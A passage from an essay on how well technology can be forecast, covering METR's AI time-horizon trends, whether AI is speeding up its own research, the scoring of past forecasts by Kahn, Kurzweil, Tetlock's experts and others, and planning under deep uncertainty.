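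|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 107 min | 143 min | 215 min | 214 min (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 158 min | 254 min | 503 min | 320 min (170–729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, about a year on | 218 min | 414 min | 1,030 min | about 720 min |

The last estimate is METR's figure as Anthropic (2026) gave it in *When AI builds itself*, about 12 hours.

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it reported a doubling time of about seven months. It calculated the two shorter doubling times later, from data that included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, so we would expect those models to lie near them, as they do. The slowest column is therefore the closest to a forecast someone could have made in early 2025, and after a year it was too low by a factor of more than three.

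That looks like a trend break, but the measurements are rough. The range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran from 32 to 106 minutes. If its true horizon was at the top of that range, the slow trend would have predicted 278 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, well inside that model's range. The doubling times between successive models in the table are even less stable, at 89 days, then 188, then about 60. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the data show a trend over several years but are too noisy to show one over shorter periods. In a note for METR (2026), one of the measure's main authors also said that many people overstated its precision.

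The measure has also changed. In January METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, which lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, so roughly half of the difference between the 196-day and 131-day trends appeared when the tasks changed, although the new collection may well be better. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

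In March METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), this lowered recent AI models' time horizons by up to 20 per cent and earlier ones by less. The effect on the trend is small. Lowering the final value by a fifth removes about a third of a doubling, which over two years would lengthen a doubling time of 89 days to about 93.

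A more serious problem is that METR is running out of difficult tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the collection nearly saturated. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A horizon of 12 hours reaches 16 in about five weeks if it doubles every 89 days, and in under twelve weeks if it doubles every 196. The measure therefore became unreliable just when a few more results could have shown which trend was right.

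### If AI speeds up AI research

A shorter doubling time does not show that AI is speeding up its own development. Companies might have spent more, found a better training method, or concentrated on the kinds of task METR uses. A feedback loop should also keep shortening the doubling time, not just shorten it once, as it does in Chalmers's example of programs designing faster computers.

METR's data up to March 2025 showed no sign of runaway feedback, which would produce a hyperbolic curve. An exponential curve fitted the time horizons much better. The horizons of models released since then suggest faster growth, but it is unclear whether the growth rate is still rising.

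The equation for research productivity shows what a loop would require. Suppose each doubling of technology also doubles the effective research effort, because AI systems do the research and improve in step with it. Then $S$ is proportional to $A$, and the growth rate is proportional to

$$A^{1-\beta}.$$

Growth accelerates if $\beta$ is less than 1 and slows if it is greater than 1, because ideas then get harder to find faster than new researchers can compensate for. With the estimate of 0.2 for chips, each doubling would raise the growth rate by 74 per cent. With the estimate of 3.4 for the whole economy, each doubling would cut the rate to about a fifth of what it was.

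These two estimates put the same loop on opposite sides of the threshold, and neither comes from AI research. The assumption that research effort would double is also generous, because researchers need computers to run their experiments, and more ideas don't give them more computers. This seems to me the two sides' main disagreement about AI, and a better fit to past horizons won't settle it.

Records of the companies' research staff, spending and computing power would help more. If the horizon kept growing faster while these grew no faster than before, AI assistance would be a likely explanation. If all three had also sped up, they might be enough to explain the faster growth. Companies could also compare similar projects done with and without AI help, though they would have to count the time people spend checking the results.

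### How to recognise a trend break

A trend break is a lasting change in a growth rate that past data did not show. People usually wait for the measured quantity to move far from its forecast before looking for a break, which can mean finding it late, as the population figures show. Comparing growth rates finds a break sooner when each year's growth can be measured well, as it can for births and deaths. It is much less useful for AI horizons, where the doubling time from one model to the next can change threefold by chance.

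For such noisy data, it is possible to estimate how long a forecaster must wait. Two trends with doubling times $T_1$ and $T_2$ move apart by

$$t\left(\frac{1}{T_1} - \frac{1}{T_2}\right)$$

doublings after $t$ days, where $T_1$ is the shorter. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5 extends about one doubling on either side of the estimate. With a range that wide, a single measurement needs about fourteen months to distinguish a doubling time of 131 days from one of 196, and about six months to distinguish 89 from 196. This assumes that the starting value is known exactly, so in practice it would take longer. Several models measured together would shorten the wait, but only if their errors were not all in the same direction.

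The forecaster also has to choose the trend and its starting date beforehand. Otherwise she can nearly always find a recent stretch that looks faster or slower than the rest, as Chislenko's giraffe shows. If she publishes a range that should contain 19 results out of 20, one model above it is only weak evidence that the rate has changed, because that will happen by chance about once in 40 times. Two in a row would happen by chance about once in 1,600 times if the errors were independent. METR's errors are not independent, because it gives successive models many of the same tasks, and a few tasks that happen to suit new models could push all of them above the range. The second result would be much more convincing if METR used new tasks and retested the older models on them.

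## How accurate technology forecasts have been

Cost-curve hindcasts test formulas, but planners also rely on people's judgement about which inventions will arrive, when, and what they will do. If nobody can predict technology, these forecasts should do no better than uninformed guesses. Researchers have checked several large collections of them, and the results depend heavily on who scored the forecasts and how.

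### Scoring a forecast

A single forecast that gives a probability is hard to call right or wrong. The usual way to grade one is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. If a forecaster gives an event a probability $p$, and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, her score is

$$(p - o)^2.$$

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 2 per cent chance scores (0.02 − 1)², or 0.96, if it happens. A forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so an average above 0.25 on yes-or-no questions is worse than answering 50 per cent every time. One very high score does not prove bad judgement, because events with a 2 per cent chance should happen one time in fifty. A forecaster who makes fifty such forecasts and sees one of the events happen will average about 0.02.

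A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. Calibration alone is of little use. Suppose it rains on 21 days out of 70. A forecaster who says 30 per cent every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Her average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21. Another forecaster says 80 per cent on 20 of the days, 16 of which are wet, and 10 per cent on the other 50, five of which are wet. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her average score is 0.11 because she can tell wet days from dry ones. To demonstrate foresight, a forecaster has to show this second skill, which statisticians call resolution or discrimination.

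Old technology forecasts seldom came with probabilities, so most studies of them simply count how many came true.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, checked the list. According to Luke Muehlhauser of the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), eight experts independently rated every forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?". A forecast passed if its average rating was at least "Okay", and about 45 per cent did. The best-rated forecasts included the widespread use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes. The worst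 included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than about half in every other field. Albright attributes the difference to the long trends of rising capability and falling cost that computing already had in 1967, which Kahn and Wiener could extend.

That is plausible, but there is another explanation. The list contained only predictions that things would happen, and none that things would not. An optimist who makes only predictions of this kind will score best in whichever field advances fastest, even if he knows no more about that field than about the rest. The economist John Kay's reading of the same forecasts fits this explanation. In *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), he argued that someone in 1966 who projected the historic pace of change in materials,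 transport and drugs would have expected far more than happened, and would have expected too little only in electronics. To separate the two explanations, a study would need forecasts in each field of what would not happen as well as what would.

Kay's observation also counts against premise 1, that technological change accelerates. If change had been speeding up everywhere, people who assumed the old pace would have underestimated progress in most fields rather than overestimated it.

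Muehlhauser was more troubled by the forecasters' confidence than by their hit rate. Kahn and Wiener wrote that one could find a responsible opinion that each innovation was very likely before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these estimates. Muehlhauser considered a milder reading but concluded that they expected nearly all of the innovations to arrive. If they had given each of the hundred innovations a 90 per cent chance, their average Brier score would have been 0.45. Giving each a 50 per cent chance would have produced a better score of 0.25, since lower Brier scores are better.

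### Fourteen per cent or seventy-six

Two later studies of long-range forecasts reached very different results. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only two affected accuracy, the method used and how far ahead the forecast was for. Forecasts made with quantitative methods were the most accurate, but the events that experts forecast were the most likely to happen eventually. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and that quantitative methods are best for predicting when. Events were as likely to happen later than forecast as earlier.

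A forecast counted as successful in this study if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. For example, a ten-year forecast made in 2000 would succeed if the event came between 2007 and 2013. About 38 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of longer ones did, even though longer forecasts were allowed a wider margin of error in years.

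*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) found an average accuracy of 76 per cent. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, both of the US Army Research Laboratory, took 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from five sources written in the 1990s, including a thriller. Ten senior Army scientists judged the statements they felt qualified to assess, mostly giving 0 for false and 1 for true, with some partial marks. Where the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the mark themselves, giving more weight to the judges who knew the field best.

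Much of the gap between 14 and 76 per cent probably comes from differences in scoring. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if anyone in any developed country had built and tested it, put it on sale or used it experimentally by 2020. Suppose a forecaster in 1995 had predicted a laser-guided shell for 2020, and one had gone on sale in 2005. Kott and Perconti would have marked the forecast true. It would have failed under the earlier study's rule, because the shell came fifteen years early and the margin was only seven and a half years.

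Each rule suits a different planner. An army planning for what it might face in 2020 needs to know whether the shell will exist by then, while a company choosing when to build a factory needs to know when the technology will arrive.

The military list's 76 per cent is also hard to interpret because the list contains contradictory forecasts. It includes forecasts that a laser on an aircraft will be able to destroy another aircraft and that laser weapons will not be available on ground or air platforms, as well as a similar pair about electromagnetic guns. About one forecast in each pair will come true whatever happens, so the pair scores about 50 per cent without any foresight. An officer who read all five sources in 1999 would have had to choose between the contradictory forecasts.

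Kott and Perconti also offer a looser measure, which counts a forecast as correct if it pointed to an area where research had advanced and was still active. Accuracy rises to 89 per cent on that measure, but the same measure would also count a 1960 forecast of commercial fusion power by 1990 as correct.

They found the same division between fields as Albright did. Statements about sensing, communication and other information technology were 87 per cent accurate on average, and those about weapons, vehicles and protection were 65 per cent accurate. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but most of these statements also predicted success rather than failure.

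### What nobody predicted

None of these percentages includes technologies that nobody forecast. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that failing to forecast a technology is as serious as a false alarm, since an enemy's unexpected weapon may do more harm than an expected weapon that never appears.

Forecasts can omit very large developments. In 1892 the American Press Association asked 74 prominent people to describe the world a century later. According to *Don't Feel Bad If You Can't Predict the Future*, in Communications of the ACM, they expected people to travel mainly by railway and pneumatic tube, and none foresaw the motorway network, broadcasting or the computer. Scoring only the predictions they made could give them some credit for the railways, but it would not count their failure to foresee the computer.

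Deutsch's objection about possibilities nobody has listed is strongest here. No one can calculate the percentage of inventions that forecasters missed, because there is no agreed way to count the ones they should have mentioned. Researchers could at least list the thirty most important technologies of a later year and count how many of them earlier forecasters had described in any form.

### One forecaster, five scores

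Ray Kurzweil made unusually many dated predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and several people have graded him.

| Who did the scoring | What they scored | Share true or mostly true |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 predictions | 86% |
| Nine volunteers recruited by Stuart Armstrong | 172 predictions for 2009 | 42% |
| A separate group of volunteers | The predictions for 2009 | 30% |
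| 34 volunteers recruited by Armstrong | 105 predictions for 2019 | 24% |
| Dan Luu | A Wikipedia list that others had credited with 86% | 7% |

*Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports the first set of volunteers' judgements. The volunteers rated 46 per cent of Kurzweil's predictions false or weakly false, and could not decide about the rest. Armstrong thought that even 30 per cent accuracy was well above chance for predictions this specific, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment."

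Judges can differ this much even if they are all honest. Many of Kurzweil's predictions contain several claims, and a strict judge marks the whole prediction wrong if one claim is wrong. If a prediction has three independent claims, each with a 70 per cent chance of being true, all three will be true only 34 per cent of the time, but scoring each claim separately would give an average of 70 per cent. Judges can also disagree about what words like "common" and "typical" mean. Kurzweil had an obvious reason to interpret his own predictions generously, while a judge who finds him irritating may be too harsh.

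The fall from 42 to 24 per cent suggests that predictions are considerably less accurate at twenty years than at ten. The comparison is more informative than any of the scores alone because the predictions came from one author and one book, and Armstrong had volunteers grade both sets on the same five-point scale. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that they judged 52 per cent of the predictions for 2019 flatly false. But many of these later predictions assumed that convincing virtual reality would be everywhere, including all five that every assessor called false. One mistake can therefore account for many failures, so the 105 predictions are much weaker evidence than 105 independent ones would be.

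Luu, a programmer who writes about technology, blames Kurzweil's method. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within a decade it would rise by more than a year every year. Luu found that the actual annual gain was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that the trend was roughly linear or flattening. Kurzweil had started with too high a rate and then assumed that it would rise.

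### How good is 45 per cent?

Muehlhauser (2019) looked for lessons in old forecasts and came away discouraged, for several reasons given in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* Many forecasts are too vague to check. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, which matters because being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed 50 per cent confidence and a bad one for someone who claimed 90. They often had little reason to try hard, since nobody had arranged to check the results. And there is usually no baseline, meaning a record of how well a simple method or an ordinary well-read person would have done on the same questions.

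A baseline matters because anyone can achieve a high score by predicting only what is nearly certain. The economist Bryan Caplan was the most accurate of the people Luu graded, at 100 per cent. He mostly makes very conservative predictions and bets against other people's rash ones. His record can help people avoid rash predictions, but it is little help in predicting which new technologies will appear.

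Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* takes a more favourable view. Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, asked the research group Arb to score non-fiction predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The three were famous for their stories, so he had not picked them for having been right. Of the predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead, Asimov got 44 per cent right, Clarke 47 per cent and Heinlein 32 per cent. On predictions that Arb rated as difficult, Asimov and Clarke did better, at 48 and 58 per cent, while Heinlein got one right out of 17.

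Karnofsky concludes that past forecasters were often overconfident but could still make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being true. Someone who read Kahn and Wiener's list in 1967 and took every "very likely" to mean "about even" would have estimated fairly accurately how many of the innovations would happen, though not which ones.

His percentages leave out predictions that the scorers found ambiguous, which makes the forecasters look a little more accurate. If we count those as misses, Asimov's score falls to 35 per cent, Clarke's to 40 and Heinlein's to 28. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb assigned each undated one the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. The scorers, working in the 2020s, also had to guess how surprising a prediction would have seemed in 1964, which is hard for anyone who grew up with the result.

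Karnofsky and Muehlhauser disagree more about how to judge predictions without a baseline than about the facts. Karnofsky thinks readers can judge for themselves how hard the predictions were. Muehlhauser wants a comparison that doesn't depend on the reader's impression. I find Karnofsky convincing that the forecasters were not guessing blindly. A random description of a future telephone would very rarely include a screen for reading documents and looking at photographs, as Asimov's did in 1964. But his evidence cannot show how much better they were than a sensible contemporary who had read the same magazines.

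A small study described by Kott and Perconti comes closer to a fair test. In 1981, researchers considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen within thirty years and nine would not. Thirteen of the predictions were correct. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so this is modest evidence of foresight over three decades, in a field that changes fairly slowly.

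### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided many of these problems by writing the questions himself. Starting in the 1980s, he collected about 27,450 predictions from 284 experts, mostly about politics and economics. Each question had a fixed list of answers, for example that a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. This let him compare the experts with random guessing, which would be right one time in three on a question with three answers.

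People often summarise the result as experts doing no better than the chimpanzee. *Communications of the ACM* does too, adding that the most famous experts did worse than chance and more humble ones slightly better. Tetlock has said that accuracy declined "toward chance five years out", but Muehlhauser looked up the scores behind this statement and found the decline smaller than he had expected. At the time, most of Tetlock's long-term results covered only three to five years, because few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due.

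Later results suggest that the decline depends on the question. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published a study of forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which countries' borders would change. A nuclear weapons programme takes many years and produces evidence that a specialist can track, while borders often change suddenly, as they did when the Soviet Union broke up.

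Tetlock also helped run the Good Judgment Project, which entered a forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence from 2011. The project's organisers found that about an hour of training in probability and common errors made people roughly 10 per cent more accurate. They identified roughly the best 2 per cent as "superforecasters", many of whom stayed ahead in later years.

Most of the tournament's questions closed within six months, but some ran for longer. According to Open Philanthropy's notes to Muehlhauser's essay, ordinary forecasters were no better than chance at picking the more likely answer about 375 days before a question closed. Superforecasters were still much better than chance at that point, and about as accurate as they were 125 days before closing. Muehlhauser says this is compatible with a slow decline in accuracy over longer periods, though these data can't show whether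 there is one. Ordinary forecasters therefore had a prediction horizon of about a year on these questions, while superforecasters had one too long for the tournament to measure.

These forecasters could revise their answers as news arrived, and most of their questions were about elections, wars and prices. Someone deciding today whether to build a laboratory that would open in 2035 cannot count on forecasting as accurately.

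### Forecasts about AI

AI researchers have made bold forecasts since the field began. In 1955, the organisers of the Dartmouth conference proposed that ten people working for a summer could make a significant advance on problems such as getting machines to use language. This forecast, the first case study in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), was far too optimistic, and AI forecasters have had a reputation for optimism ever since.

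Recent errors have often gone the other way. In the summer and autumn of 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part in a forecasting tournament on long-term risks to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares their forecasts with results up to mid-2025. By then, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, and the two groups had done about equally well overall.

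But both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 2.3 per cent, and specialists 8.6 per cent, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached that standard in July 2025. Treated as single forecasts, those averages have Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84. Across four AI benchmarks, including this one, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and specialists 24.6 per cent.

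The four bad misses all depended on how quickly the same kind of AI system improved, so it is fairer to count them as one large mistake than as four independent ones. The forecasters did not underestimate technology in general, since they expected faster progress than occurred on some of the climate questions, such as capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no clear relationship between people's short-term forecasting accuracy and their views about long-term risk. The resolved questions therefore don't yet show whose forecasts for 2100 to trust.

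The Institute now also surveys a standing panel of experts. In results published in June 2026, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert put the date at 2050. Under the survey's demanding definition, AI must outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to put more weight on earlier dates than the panel did, though 2050 could still be right, because a system can pass tests well before it can do every job.

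*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, erred in the other direction. It described month by month how AI systems might take over AI research and become superintelligent by about the end of 2027. It forecast that AI agents would solve 85 per cent of a standard set of programming problems by mid-2025, but the best score that summer was about 75 per cent. In early 2026 the group graded the scenario's first year and found that measured progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, although most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

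At 65 per cent of the forecast pace, events due at the end of 2027 would arrive around the middle of 2029. This estimate assumes a constant pace, but in the scenario progress speeds up as AI systems take over more of the research, and a single year is hardly enough to test that. The group was also grading its own work. Still, it published numbers early enough for others to check and then reported that its forecast had been too fast, which few of the forecasters in the older studies did.

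Forecasts of when general AI will arrive have not always moved earlier when AI has improved faster than expected. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has a long-running question on when "weakly general AI" will arrive. In spring 2023 its users expected it around 2026, but by July 2026 their median date was August 2028. Between those dates, AI systems passed many tests sooner than forecasters expected.

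Both can be true because the Metaculus question requires a single system to pass a conversation test, do well in a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game, among other things. The date depends on which requirement takes longest to meet and on whether anyone builds one system that meets them all, so rapid progress on the exam does not bring it forward. A planner who used the Metaculus date as a general measure of AI progress would have concluded that the field was slowing down. Looking only at test scores might have led them to expect general AI too soon.

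### Rate, content and consequences compared

Forecasts of rates have been accurate for quantities that change slowly. Muehlhauser cites a precise forecast from 1980 that world population would grow by 55 per cent between 1975 and 2000, and it grew by about 50 per cent. Another, from 1972, was that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million in 2000, and the true figure was about 370. The cost-curve hindcasts add many more cases, with measured error ranges.

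But forecasts of growth rates can also be badly wrong. A 1967 forecast in the same collection predicted that installed power in the European Economic Community would grow a hundredfold, to 370,000 megawatts in 2000. The figures only make sense if they refer to nuclear power, and the forecast was about three times too high, even if we include countries that joined later. Governments and electricity companies stopped ordering reactors, partly because of cost and partly because of public opposition, though no physical limit prevented the growth. Kurzweil's life expectancy figures were wrong because the trend he extended was not in the data.

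A forecast can be right about how fast hardware will improve and wrong about when computers will be able to do a particular task. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would have a memory of about a billion binary digits, and would imitate a person so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling which was which after five minutes. A billion binary digits is about 125 megabytes, close to the memory of an ordinary home computer in 2000. No program at that time came close to imitating a person that well. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, questioners took the AI system GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time after five-minute conversations, so this part of Turing's forecast came true about 25 years late.

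Forecasts of technology's effects have the weakest record. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions from that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than those about the technology itself. Technical expertise made little difference to accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject made none.

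Karnofsky's data suggest the same conclusion. Arb separated predictions about what technology would be able to do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Subtracting the figures for the first group from the totals gives the figures for the second.

| Writer | Correct predictions about what technology could do | Correct predictions about its interaction with the economy or culture |
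|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

All three did worse on the second group. Some of the numbers are small, and the scorers set aside another eight of Asimov's technical predictions as ambiguous, but Wise found the same pattern in forecasts by different people about a different period.

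The consequences of a technology are harder to forecast, partly because people find their own uses for a device, and partly because a new technology may increase demand for the one it seems to replace. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* notes that both supporters and opponents of the railways expected them to make horses redundant. Instead, trade grew, and people needed horses to carry goods to and from the stations. A British horse breeder who closed his business in 1840 because he correctly foresaw a national railway network would have left a trade that kept growing for another 65 years.

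## Whether planning can do without prediction

The horse breeder who closed his business in 1840 would have done better to ignore the railways and watch his orders. If planners in general can respond to current conditions instead of relying on predictions, they can accept premise 4 of the incomprehensibility argument, that nobody can predict what nobody understands, and still reject premise 5, that long-range planning is futile.

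In *Nanotechnology and Societal Transformation*, a paper for a US government workshop, the science policy scholars Crow and Sarewitz (2001) argued that people can prepare for nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, without predicting its future. They called such prediction "an impossible task" but rejected the common argument that this rules out preparation. In their view, preparation requires knowledge to act on, the ability to learn from experience, close attention to the present, and institutions resilient enough to adapt in time.

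Their best historical example is unemployment. Before factories, most families in hard times could fall back on farming, barter or another trade. Factory workers could not, so a downturn might leave them with nothing. Societies later responded with trade unions, insurance and economic policies to keep people in work. Nobody in 1750 could have designed unemployment insurance, because the problem hardly existed yet. The people who eventually designed it did so by watching what happened.

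But it took them a long time. Britain introduced national unemployment insurance in 1911, more than a century after factories began to spread, and Crow and Sarewitz themselves cited the squalor of nineteenth-century London as a failure of policy. To shorten such delays, they proposed tracking nanotechnology's funding, patents and products from the start, and studying how societies had responded to earlier inventions.

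### Bostrom's reply

Bostrom answered that each of these capacities depends on prediction. Learning from experience is useful only if the lessons will still apply. Attention to the present helps only if present conditions are evidence of what comes next, and choosing a resilient institution requires some idea of the shocks it will face. The horse breeder who relied on an order book was also making a forecast. A foal needs about four years to grow strong enough for heavy work, so orders in 1840 were a good guide only if demand in 1844 would be similar.

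Crow and Sarewitz also made predictions. They thought the first useful nanotechnologies would probably be sensors, and that some of the earliest uses would be military. They worried that medical sensors would let insurers tell who was likely to die in middle age and who would live to 105, which would make it harder to spread risk across all customers. They described such ideas as "simple extrapolations of current trends," so they still relied on loose forecasts, though they did without detailed ones.

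Bostrom accepted that flexible plans are often a good idea and that it sometimes makes sense just to react quickly. But he argued that there may be traps that people can avoid only through foresight. Ozone depletion was nearly such a trap. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, although nobody had yet measured any loss. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut production worldwide. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so if everyone had waited for visible harm, much more harm would have been unavoidable by then. Even with these measures, scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover only in the 2060s.

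But Crow and Sarewitz could use the same case. Molina and Rowland did not predict a hole over Antarctica, where icy clouds speed up ozone destruction. British scientists were able to report it in 1985 because they had measured the ozone there since the 1950s, and their discovery helped persuade governments to act. The prediction gave people an early start, and routine monitoring showed that the problem was worse than predicted.

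### Predict, then act

Three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, criticised a more specific way of using forecasts. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, call it "predict-then-act". (This Popper is Steven, not Karl.) An analyst lists the possible outcomes of each option, gives outcome $i$ a probability $p_i$ and a value $u_i$, and recommends the option with the highest expected value:

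$$\sum_i p_i u_i.$$

Lempert and colleagues agree that this works well when the probabilities have a solid basis. Probabilities for the next many decades usually lack one, because a radical invention or a political revolution could matter more than anything in the analysis, and nobody knows how likely such events are. Experts also tend to underestimate how often they will be surprised. A plan that is best for the expected future may therefore do badly in a different one.

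Another problem is that people with a stake in the decision can choose probabilities that support the option they prefer. A group that wants to cut greenhouse gas emissions now can assume that clean energy will soon be cheap, while a group that wants to wait can assume it will stay expensive. Neither can prove the other wrong about a date fifty years away.

Lempert and colleagues call this situation deep uncertainty. It exists when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of how the world works, the probabilities to put into it, or how to value the outcomes.

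The idea of deep uncertainty goes back to the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he used "risk" for cases where people know how often each outcome occurs in a group of similar cases, and "uncertainty" for cases too unusual to belong to such a group. A company insuring a hundred thousand houses against fire faces risk, while the founder of a firm that makes something nobody has ever sold faces uncertainty. Deep uncertainty is broader than Knight's uncertainty because it also covers disagreement about models and values. Two governments could accept the same odds of an accident at a nuclear plant and still disagree about how much the harm to future generations should count.

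### Whether every choice implies odds

Knight weakened his own distinction by conceding that when people consider a single case by itself, they act the same way whether or not they can measure the uncertainty. They turn their opinion into something like odds, he wrote, and act on it.

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, go further and say that any consistent set of choices implies a view of the odds. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain conditions of consistency acts as if she had assigned probabilities and maximised expected value. Suppose a town can spend $10 million on a barrier that would prevent $100 million of flood damage. If the cost is $C$ and the loss is $L$, and only money matters, building is worthwhile when the probability of the flood satisfies

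$$p > \frac{C}{L},$$

which here is 10 per cent. Council members who refuse to estimate the chance of a flood but vote for the barrier are acting as if it were above 10 per cent.

That is right, but it requires very little of them, because they should build whether the chance is 20 per cent or 60. Lempert and colleagues suggest that analysts who do use probabilities should ask how different these would have to be to change the conclusion. People who can't agree on the exact chance of a flood may still agree that it is above 10 per cent.

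Daniel Ellsberg challenged Savage's conditions in 1961. He described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball, and each bet pays $100 if it wins.

| Bet | Wins if the ball is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Red | 1/3 |
| B | Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| C | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| D | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

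Many people prefer A to B and D to C, but no set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring A to B implies that black is less likely than red. But C and D both win on yellow, so preferring D to C implies that black is more likely than red. Ellsberg reported that some people, including Savage, kept to these choices even after thinking about the conflict.

Someone who chooses A and D knows exactly what her chance of winning each bet is, and it is not obviously foolish to value that. A Bayesian can still call the choice a common mistake, like underestimating exponential growth. Ellsberg's example shows that people can have reasons to treat unknown odds differently from known ones. But people who choose A are relying on the fact that a third of the balls are red, so the example doesn't show that anyone can choose sensibly with no view of the odds.

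John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, attack the use of made-up probabilities more directly in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). One of their examples is the 2011 meeting at which Barack Obama had to decide whether to raid a house in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might be living. His advisers' estimates of the probability that bin Laden was there ranged from about 30 or 40 per cent to 95 per cent. Obama said it was fifty-fifty. Kay and King take this to mean that he did not know and would have to decide without knowing.

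Kay and King are probably right that a more exact number would not have helped him. But by ordering the raid he showed that he thought the chance was high enough to justify the danger to the troops, which is all the Bayesian reply requires. They also point out that sensible people often refuse to bet when they don't understand the odds. Planners seldom have that option, because a town that postpones its barrier is still exposed to the next flood.

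### What remains of the dispute

Most objections to prediction in planning are objections to relying on point forecasts, which name a single outcome, such as the price of solar panels in 2040. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* recommends a method that combines scenarios with features of probabilistic risk analysis, although its title seems to reject forecasting altogether.

Lempert and colleagues also use general knowledge to decide which futures are plausible enough to consider. For example, they say that matter is conserved, that successful technologies spread in a familiar pattern, and that economic growth is unlikely to average more than 4 per cent a year over the twenty-first century. The growth limit is a substantial prediction. At 4 per cent a year, the world economy would grow about fifty-fold in a century. Analysts who followed this judgement would not test their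 plans against anything faster, including a jump to a new growth mode of the kind Hanson described, even though their plans might fail worst in that future.

Crow and Sarewitz, Lempert and colleagues, and Bostrom could all agree that a plan needs predictions of some kind but should not depend on a single point forecast. They would still disagree about how much effort should go into better forecasts and how much into reacting faster. The right balance depends on how long people take to react and how much changes in the meantime.

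### Collingridge's dilemma

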